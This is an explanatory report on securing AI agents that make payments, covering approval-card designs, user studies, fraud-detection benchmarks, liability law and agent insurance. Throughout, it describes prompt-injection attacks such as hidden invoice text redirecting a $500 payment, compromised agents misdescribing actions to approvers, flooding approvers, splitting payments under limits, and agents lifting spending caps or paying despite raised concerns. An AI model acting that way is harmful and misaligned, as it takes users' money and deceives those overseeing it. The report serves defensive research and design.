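Suppose a fooled agent has prepared a payment to a thief but asks its principal to approve a $45 payment to a camera shop. If the agent writes the approval message, the principal sees only the shop's name. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects a payment only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that follows. European rules for online payments already have similar requirements. The payer must see the amount and payee, and changing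 either one invalidates the approval.

Their own design, ASU, works as follows:

1. The agent requests a payment. A gateway on a separate computer turns the request into a fixed record of the payee, the amount and every other detail, and computes its hash.
2. The gateway builds an approval card from this record and displays it on the principal's phone. The agent's explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
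3. The principal approves, and the phone signs a message that includes the hash, using a key the agent can't reach.
4. The gateway carries out the payment in its stored record, once. If the agent submits different details, the gateway refuses.

A carelessly built card can mislead users. AP2's sample card shows a payee name that the merchant chooses, but the mandate is bound to a separate merchant identifier, so two different payees can look the same on screen.

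The researchers compared nine designs:

| Design | What the approver gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | The payment goes ahead |
| Chat confirmation | A question in the agent's own chat | A compromised agent can answer it |
| Agent-written card | A card on another device | The description can be false |
| Session approval | A request to approve the whole session | The agent can change the payment afterwards |
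| One-time code | A code that names no payment | The code isn't tied to a payment |
| Payee and amount only | A trusted card with two details | Other harmful details stay hidden |
| Card on the agent's computer | A full trusted card | An attacker may control that computer |
| ASU | A full trusted card on a phone | The approver may believe the agent's explanation |
| ASU without the explanation | The same card without the agent's text | The approver may still overlook a detail |

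In the tests, the approver was either a program with an assumed error rate or a language model. No people took part, so the results don't measure how often people would catch an attack.

The four attacks that changed or reused an action after approval succeeded every time against session approval and never against ASU. The ASU result follows from its design, since the gateway carries out only what the principal approved.

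The benefit of the trusted card depends much more on the approver. In 609 simulated attacks, the agent described the expected action while requesting a harmful one. With an agent-written card, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With ASU, 3% succeeded if the simulated approver compared the card with the task, but 54% did if it believed the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation reduced the 54% to 5%.

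In tests where the agent described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks got past a simulated approver who saw only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for one who saw the full card. With the shorter card, someone buying a camera might not notice that the order includes a monthly subscription.

Some companies already let a language model approve an agent's actions. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones:

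| Result | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, all models together | 30% | 98% |
| Range across models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

In one case, the agent sent a requested email with a hidden copy to an attacker. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, but refused it when shown the card, which listed both recipients.

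The 16% rate of false refusals with the card is inflated, because most of them happened when the test emails contained placeholder text where a real report should have been. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%.

The phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own computer, but none of the attacks took over that computer's screen, so a principal worried about malware still has a good reason to use a second device.

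On 97 harmless tasks, the designs that tied approval to the action averaged 0.75 approval prompts per task, and every task finished. That is a modest burden for occasional purchases, but an agent that buys data all day would quickly generate many prompts.

### How people respond

An approval card can be accurate and still leave out information the approver needs. Suppose a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text makes the agent copy the full invoices into the file, and the agent then asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The card shows the right recipient and a normal file name, so the approver also needs to know how the agent made the file.

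Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests through one of four interfaces:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
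| Those details, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably made the volunteers more alert than they would be in daily use. Even so, those with the best interface approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

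People also approve purchases they never asked for, even when the approval prompt describes them accurately. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent tried to add $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass, which were not part of its task. One group was asked to approve every action, one was asked only about actions that a model had not already allowed, and one set its own rules beforehand.

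| Result | Approved every action | Model screened first | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |

Setting rules rarely settled these decisions in advance, because 31 of the 35 people in that group chose "ask" for spending. The percentages in the last column cover only those 31, so they don't prove that writing rules makes people more permissive. Participants also had no money at stake. All three groups reported feeling in control, which suggests a user's confidence is a poor measure of protection.

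People seem to find it even harder to notice deception by an agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people were given realistic tasks with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% noticed the attack. The paper recommends warnings that interrupt the work and are quick to check. For example, a warning that the payee is new could include the payee's details so that the principal needn't look for them.

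### Approval fatigue

People who get too many approval prompts may stop reading them or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users did this because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in one session.

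A compromised agent can exploit an approver's fatigue by sending requests until one is approved. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on such floods in any of the seven agent frameworks they could test. In their simulations, flooding always succeeded when there was no limit on requests. It still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time under ASU, which allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals.

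In one simulation, the approver became more likely to say yes with each request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, and 62% when it never asked. The ranking of these policies changed under other assumptions about fatigue, so these figures don't show which is best.

Yan suggests that software could propose a standing rule after a user repeatedly approves the same payee. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. The software should therefore ask the user to confirm the rule and should limit its scope, for instance to one payee and a maximum amount.

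### When A-VIP asks about spending

One way to reduce confirmation prompts is to ask only when the agent spends more than the task seems to require. The confirmation rule in A-VIP, the defense by Louck and colleagues, works this way. It caught all 68 manipulated choices, but it also interrupted all 16 honest purchases that had no budget. It interrupted none of the eight honest purchases that had one.

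A-VIP interrupted all 16 honest purchases, but the more expensive product was the right choice in every one, so it would interrupt ordinary shopping less often. It also asked for approval of the 68 manipulated choices, but nobody had to answer, so the result doesn't show how many of them people would have stopped. If people approved these purchases as often as Yan's participants approved the lounge pass, they would stop only about 26 to 46 of the 68.

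Setting a budget stops the agent from asking for confirmation, even for the $49 camera, so a principal could set a $50 ceiling and separately ask to approve any camera that costs more than the cheapest match. The budget also needs protection from the agent. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten frontier models lifted users' spending caps in tests by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers.

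Relying on the agent to decide when to ask for human approval would be risky. In *ScamWorld* (2026), a simulated environment for testing agents against online fraud, agents that had raised a concern still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23%). They did so in only three of 360 episodes that involved passwords, card details or wallet access. Some agents treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees, although having a limit was not clearly linked to going ahead. Ordinary code could pause a payment whenever the agent records a concern, so that the agent can't dismiss the concern.

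### Why fraud systems misread agents

Banks often judge a payment by comparing it with the customer's past behavior. Typical signals include the amount, the time of day, the time since the last payment and whether the customer has used the merchant before. An agent that is working properly can easily look suspicious by buying something at 3 a.m. or paying ten new sellers within a minute. These checks can also miss an agent that has been tricked, because it uses the right card to buy an expected product at a reasonable price.

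*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) adds information about the agent, such as its identity and spending limit, to fraud detection. The system was tested on synthetic card payments with simulated agents and attacks. It rejected every payment outside an agent's permitted scope, which a fixed rule can also do. It was much weaker against compromised agents with valid credentials, approving 27% of their payments. It rejected or sent to review 1.03% of legitimate payments.

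Data about the agents improved fraud detection only slightly. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed fraud and false alarms, rose from 52.1% to 67.5% with data on past behavior, and then to 69.5% when data on the agent was added. Ogunsusi simulated the agents' behavior, so banks can't assume the same accuracy with real agents.

### Agentic Commerce Bench

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested fraud detection on twenty classes of attack. They generated the payments artificially, using prices and failure rates from real x402 services. They distinguish five levels at which someone could monitor a purchase:

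| Level | What a monitor can see |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's reasoning and the text it has read |
| Payment request | The amount, payee, service and payment identifier |
| Settlement | Whether the money moved |
| Seller | Past prices, reliability and age |
| Principal | The agent's authority and the firm's total spending |

No single party sees all five. For example, if someone substitutes a payee after the agent has decided, the agent's reasoning contains no trace of the change.

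The tests used detectors only for the agent and the payment request. Srivastava and Paul set the alarm thresholds using honest payments, aiming to flag at most 10% of honest sessions, and the system flagged 6.5%. These are the results for the fourteen classes that don't involve a genuine seller taking too much:

| Kind of attack | Share of sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Breaking a payment rule | False identity 100%; reused payment identifier 96%; amount over the limit 90%; too many payments 11%; substituted payee 6%; purchase outside the agent's field 3% |
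| Staying within the rules each time | Steadily rising amounts 89%; split payments 53%; disguised services 6%; changing payees 0% |
| Misleading or misusing the agent | Planning to evade limits 72%; actions that contradict stated intentions 59%; injected instructions 38%; poisoned tool descriptions 35% |

Each class had only about 30 sessions, so a typical figure could be off by as much as 19 percentage points. Detection also depends on how many false alarms an operator will accept. The payment-request detectors' overall detection rate rose from 26% to 69% when the allowed false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 20%.

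Existing security tools may not fill the gaps. The security scanner garak caught an ordinary attempt to make a model ignore its rules, but it found none of the attacks in the four classes that involve the agent's reasoning. The scanner was checking for jailbreaks, and a plan to split a payment to stay under a limit doesn't look like one.

### When the seller is genuine

In the other six classes, the seller has the right web domain and payment address, so it correctly passes identity checks. It also usually delivers something real.

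| What the seller does | Share of sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Charges more than the quoted price | 3% |
| Charges some buyers more than others | 6% |
| Adds an unjustified fee | 0% |
| Reveals extra charges bit by bit | 43% |
| Gets the agent to pay again when it retries | 100% |
| Takes full price but delivers a cheaper version | 4% |

A genuine data service might list a price of one cent but charge 1.3 cents. This 30% overcharge is hard to spot because legitimate charges can also differ from the quoted price. In the benchmark, 14.6% of legitimate purchases cost at least 15% more than quoted. To stay within its false-alarm limit, the system tolerated increases of up to 45%, so it missed most overcharging.

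The fraud monitoring looked for duplicate payments, so it caught every seller that profited from retries. It also flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice by accident. The flags are useful for recovering money, but they don't show which sellers were dishonest.

Binding the payment to a signed quote, as AP2 does with its checkout, would expose a charge above that quote, but not a quote the seller had already inflated. Srivastava and Paul think price histories are the most promising unused source of evidence, because a seller can't easily change what other buyers paid. If the seller delivered a cheaper version at full price, that would still go unnoticed unless somebody checked what arrived.

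### When checking costs more than the payment

The median payment in the x402 data was $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, 143 times as much. In their test, the system cost $138 to run, including $123 for reviews, and protected $18 of payments. Even at ten cents a review, the system would cost more than the payments were worth.

For very small payments, the paper recommends that a person review an agent's overall record once enough warning signs accumulate. Its model breaks even at a median payment of around five cents. Individual reviews become affordable for larger purchases, since a $1 review would add only 2% to the cost of a $50 camera.

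## Who bears the loss when a tricked agent pays?

Suppose a person lets an agent pay household bills from a bank account. A fraudster emails a copy of the plumber's $500 invoice, with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent sends the $500 to the fraudster. The fraudster owes the money back but has usually disappeared, so somebody else bears the loss.

Under payment law, who bears the loss usually depends on whether the payer authorised the payment. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment, while the payer normally bears the loss from an authorised one, with some exceptions. This test works fairly well when a thief uses a stolen card or when a person types in a transfer. A tricked agent fits neither case, because the person authorised the agent to pay bills but not to pay the fraudster.

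The result depends heavily on how the $500 travels:

| Route | Main question | Who probably loses the $500 |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer | Did the customer give the agent access to the account? | The customer, although no ruling or guidance confirms it |
| US credit card | Did the goods arrive as agreed? | The seller, or the seller's bank |
| UK bank transfer | Did the customer consent to this payment or fall victim to a scam? | Unsettled |
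| Stablecoin | Does anyone have a duty to refund it? | The customer |

### A US debit card or bank transfer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, cover electronic payments from consumers' accounts. According to the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

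An exception applies when the consumer has given someone an "access device", meaning a card, a code or another means of access. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* makes the consumer fully liable if that person, for example a relative, exceeds the authority given, unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

If an agent is like the relative, the customer loses the $500. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers this largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats the status of an agent, especially a compromised one, as an open question, even though the association's members would benefit from the exception. Chargeflow (2026), which sells dispute software, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

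Much depends on who "initiated" the transfer:

- **The customer**, with the agent as a tool. The transfer then falls outside the definition, and the customer loses.
- **The company that runs the agent.** It had access from the customer and exceeded its authority, so the customer loses.
- **The fraudster**, with the agent as a tool. The fraudster had no authority, so the bank has to refund the payment.

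The CFPB's examples give the customer some support for the third reading. If a fraudster hacks a phone and pays from its mobile wallet, the transfer is unauthorised. If a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a password, the customer hasn't "furnished" an access device. But in both examples the fraudster gets hold of the wallet or password, while hidden text in an invoice misleads software that already has one with the customer's permission. The first two readings therefore seem to fit the rules better.

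The customer would have a much stronger claim if the hidden text had made the agent reveal the card number and the fraudster had then used it. The loss would still be $500, but the fraudster would have obtained the means of access by fraud.

If the payment does count as unauthorised, the customer loses at most $50. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, late notice of a lost or stolen card can raise the limit to $500, but only to cover later transfers that prompt notice would have prevented. If there is only one payment, the limit stays at $50. The bank also has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer, and it can't make the customer bear more of the loss for being careless.

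Businesses have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of state laws, governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. Goodwin explains that even an unauthorised order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. An agent that logs in correctly would normally satisfy the procedure, so the firm would lose the $500.

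### A card dispute

Suppose the agent uses a credit card to buy a $500 camera from a fake shop, and the camera never arrives. The customer could call the payment unauthorised, but a credit card payment made with "apparent authority" counts as authorised. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

US law also lets a cardholder dispute a purchase when the goods don't arrive as agreed, which is easier because nobody has to decide what the agent had permission to do. The card issuer credits the customer after a reasonable investigation and recovers the money from the seller's side. If the shop has vanished, its bank usually bears the loss. The card networks' rules add refund rights and zero-liability policies that go beyond the law, and they cover debit cards too.

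This protection depends on a failed delivery. The principal received the worthless $49 camera listed in the signed cart, and the seller lied about the $32 model. A dispute over "goods not as described" would therefore be difficult, though not hopeless.

Honest sellers face the opposite problem, because a customer who dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to report it as a delivery failure. Large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to the company that provides the agent, but Goodwin doubts that small ones have the bargaining power. A merchant with too many disputes may also face penalties or lose the ability to accept cards.

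### A UK bank transfer

UK customers have two ways to recover a bank transfer. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and banks must promptly refund unauthorised payments. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending money. This scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. The sending and receiving banks share the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim.

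RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, argues that a tricked agent's payment could count as neither an unauthorised payment nor a reimbursable scam. In its hypothetical example, a small business's agent pays an invoice containing hidden text. The bank can say that the business consented in advance by letting the agent pay invoices. The reimbursement rules define a scam as a case in which the fraudster has used dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", but here the fraudster deceived only software.

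The customer can reasonably reply that if the agent's instruction counts as the customer's consent, then deceiving the agent should count as deceiving the customer. If the agent's acts aren't the customer's, then the customer didn't consent. A bank appears inconsistent if it treats the agent as the customer when deciding whether there was consent but not when deciding whether there was deception.

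The bank could make its position consistent, however, by arguing that the customer personally consented to any payment the agent might choose when they set it up, and that nobody deceived them then. So RUSI has identified a real gap, but its size depends on how broad that consent was. Consent to settle whatever invoices arrive might cover a payment to a new account, but consent to pay known suppliers at verified bank details doesn't.

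RUSI offers little evidence that such losses are already common. Its invoice case is hypothetical, and in its main real example ChatGPT recommended copycat shoe shops to people, who would have had to make any payment themselves. The legal question would need an answer even if the losses were rare, because a bank has to decide each claim it receives.

The European Union is also changing its rules through a new Payment Services Regulation, which the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on in November 2025. It would refund customers when a fraudster poses as their bank, but this refund wouldn't cover someone who paid a fake plumber. It would also make payment providers bear losses if they lack adequate fraud prevention, so a customer could claim a loss if the bank hadn't checked whether the payee's name matched the account. How these rules would apply to a deceived agent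 is unsettled.

### A stablecoin transfer

If the agent pays the $500 in stablecoins, there is no card issuer to reverse the charge. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is uncertain whether Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency, and warns that new payment systems such as x402 may lack the protections of card networks.

The customer's chances of getting the money back may depend on who holds the wallet. Regulation E applies to banks and to other companies that hold a consumer's account, so a customer whose tokens are with such a company could argue that the company has the same duties as a bank. If the agent controls the secret key, there is no such company to claim from, and the customer has to hope that the recipient returns the money or that the stablecoin's issuer freezes it in time.

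An agent that chooses the payment method with the lowest fee could give up a refund right worth far more to its principal than the saving. The principal can avoid this by limiting the agent to card payments for larger purchases.

### Claims against the company behind the agent

A customer who can't recover the money from a bank may seek it from the company that provides the agent. Goodwin thinks most of the legal risk lies in these disputes, because no US statute settles them and courts would have to look at what the user asked for, how the agent processed the request and what records exist.

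The customer may be able to recover little under the contract. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. A small firm that pays $20 a month would have a cap of $240, less than half of the $500. Many online services also require arbitration and bar class actions, and few people would pursue $500 alone.

The law of agency might help if the software legally counted as an agent. Human agents owe their principals loyalty and care, and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the standard definition assumes an agent who can consent to the role, so it is unclear whether software, or the company behind it, owes any of these duties.

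### What banks, networks and merchants want

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia published a joint report warning about shopping agents. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes the report as saying that customers "are not sure whether they will be protected". The banks worry about agents that type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

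Banks want agents to be disclosed in each transaction and the agents' decisions to be more transparent. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), they also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after the payment. These proposals would make disputes easier to decide, but they don't settle who should pay when the record shows that a stranger fooled the agent. Banks have an interest in the answer because they often have to refund unauthorised payments.

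The card networks are writing their own rules. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. EMVCo (2026), the card networks' technical body, published a draft framework in September 2026 on how to establish that a consumer delegated a purchase to an agent. Mastercard acknowledges that a payment can be "technically authorized" without reflecting what the user intended. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, the payment processor Worldpay considers the split of liability between merchant, issuer and agent provider largely unresolved, except in cases of straightforward fraud.

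Industry groups mostly oppose new laws. UK Finance's *Response to call for views* (2025), from the British banks' trade body, asks regulators to work out how existing rules apply to agents before writing new ones. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), from the foundation that oversees company identifiers, argues that the law can already allocate liability but reliable evidence is missing. Better evidence would settle many disputes, but not the UK dispute over whether deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the customer. Somebody would still have to decide that even with a perfect record of the invoice, the hidden text and the payment.

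Consumer groups' views are harder to establish. The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America took part in the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium, but the event's rules kept most comments anonymous.

### When a signed mandate counts against the user

AP2's mandates supply part of the evidence that banks and networks want. Whom this evidence helps depends on when things went wrong:

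| What went wrong | What the signed records show | Whom they help |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant charges $60 for a $45 cart | The charge doesn't match the cart | The user |
| The agent pays somebody who isn't on the approved list | The payment exceeded the mandate, and a firm failed to refuse it | The user |
| Hidden text changes the payee, and the mandate has no list | A valid chain of approval from the user to the fraudster | The bank |
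| A merchant's text raises the limit from $50 to $80 before the user approves | The user approved $80 | The merchant and the bank |

FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes mandates as a defence against prompt injection that alters an agent's instructions in transit. But if the instructions were altered before signing, the signature makes the altered version look authentic, and a bank that has to show the payment was authorised can present the signature as proof.

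The user could still contest what the signature means. In the $80 camera purchase that Aviv and colleagues demonstrated, the user could present a copy of the misleading approval screen, the original request and the merchant's catalogue text as evidence that they never meant to allow that price. The mandate contains none of these, so somebody has to save them separately. The six banks' proposed record would include at least the original request.

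A customer who proves that the agent broke the mandate might still bear the loss under Regulation E, which can make customers liable when someone exceeds the authority they were given. The customer could argue that the mandate served as advance notice to the bank that other payments weren't authorised. This argument is untested, and it works only if the bank received the mandate before making the payment.

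### Insurance that pays when an agent breaks a rule

Hua and colleagues propose a way to compensate users without deciding whether a payment was authorised. In their verifiable agent insurance, published in October 2026, the agent's provider promises that the agent will keep certain rules and deposits money to back the promise. It works as follows:

1. **Promise.** The provider registers a rule, such as "pay only the accounts on this list", with a fixed payout. A program on a blockchain holds the deposit and stores a hash of the rule, so the provider can't quietly change it later.
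2. **Record.** Software around the model logs every tool call and every approval by the user. After each entry, it signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the user.
3. **Claim.** A user who notices a breach files a claim and puts down a bond.
4. **Check.** The provider has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. The verifier compares it with the signed hashes and then runs the rule on it.
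5. **Payment.** If the agent broke the rule, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If it didn't, the provider keeps the bond. If the log is missing or altered, the user wins automatically.

In the $500 case, the log would show a transfer to an account that wasn't on the list. The user wouldn't have to prove who hid the text in the invoice or how it fooled the model. The provider also couldn't win by withholding its records, as it might in an ordinary claim.

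The bond discourages hopeless claims but not doubtful ones. If *q* is the chance of winning, *p* the payout and *b* the bond, a claim is worth filing when

*q × p > (1 − q) × b*.

With a $500 payout and a $50 bond, a user would gain on average from any claim with more than about a 9% chance of success.

In tests with AgentDojo, the system detected 94.4% of successful prompt-injection attacks on one model and 91.9% on the other. The detection rates would probably be lower in real use, because the researchers wrote some of the rules with the benchmark's attacks in mind, including one that forbade sending a particular phishing link. A provider would have to write its rules before knowing what an attacker will try.

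The system also raised false alarms in 6.7% of runs without a violation. In one, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The system flagged the email because the address wasn't on the formal list of recipients. A bill-paying agent would have the same problem if its user typed a plumber's new account number into the request.

The system doesn't cover some losses. It can check "never pay account 183509" but not "never buy a bad camera", so the $49 purchase breaks no rule and leads to no payout. It also can't check what an agent did through another agent that keeps no compatible log, and it relies on the provider to install the recording software honestly.

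The payout may not match the loss. The provider sets it in advance, and each promise pays at most once per session, so a user whose agent sends a fraudster $500 five times in one session would receive a single payout. A dishonest user could also trick an agent into breaking a rule and collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its rules no matter who tries to fool it, but such fraud would make generous payouts expensive to offer.

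The deposit can also run out. In the researchers' example, it is ten times the payout, so an eleventh successful claim would have to wait until the provider added money. Ordinary insurers rely on most customers not having an accident on the same day, but one hidden instruction on a popular website could fool thousands of copies of the same agent within hours. A provider could also empty the deposit by triggering breaches in its own sessions. Hua and colleagues haven't yet worked out how large the deposits should be or what such a promise should cost.
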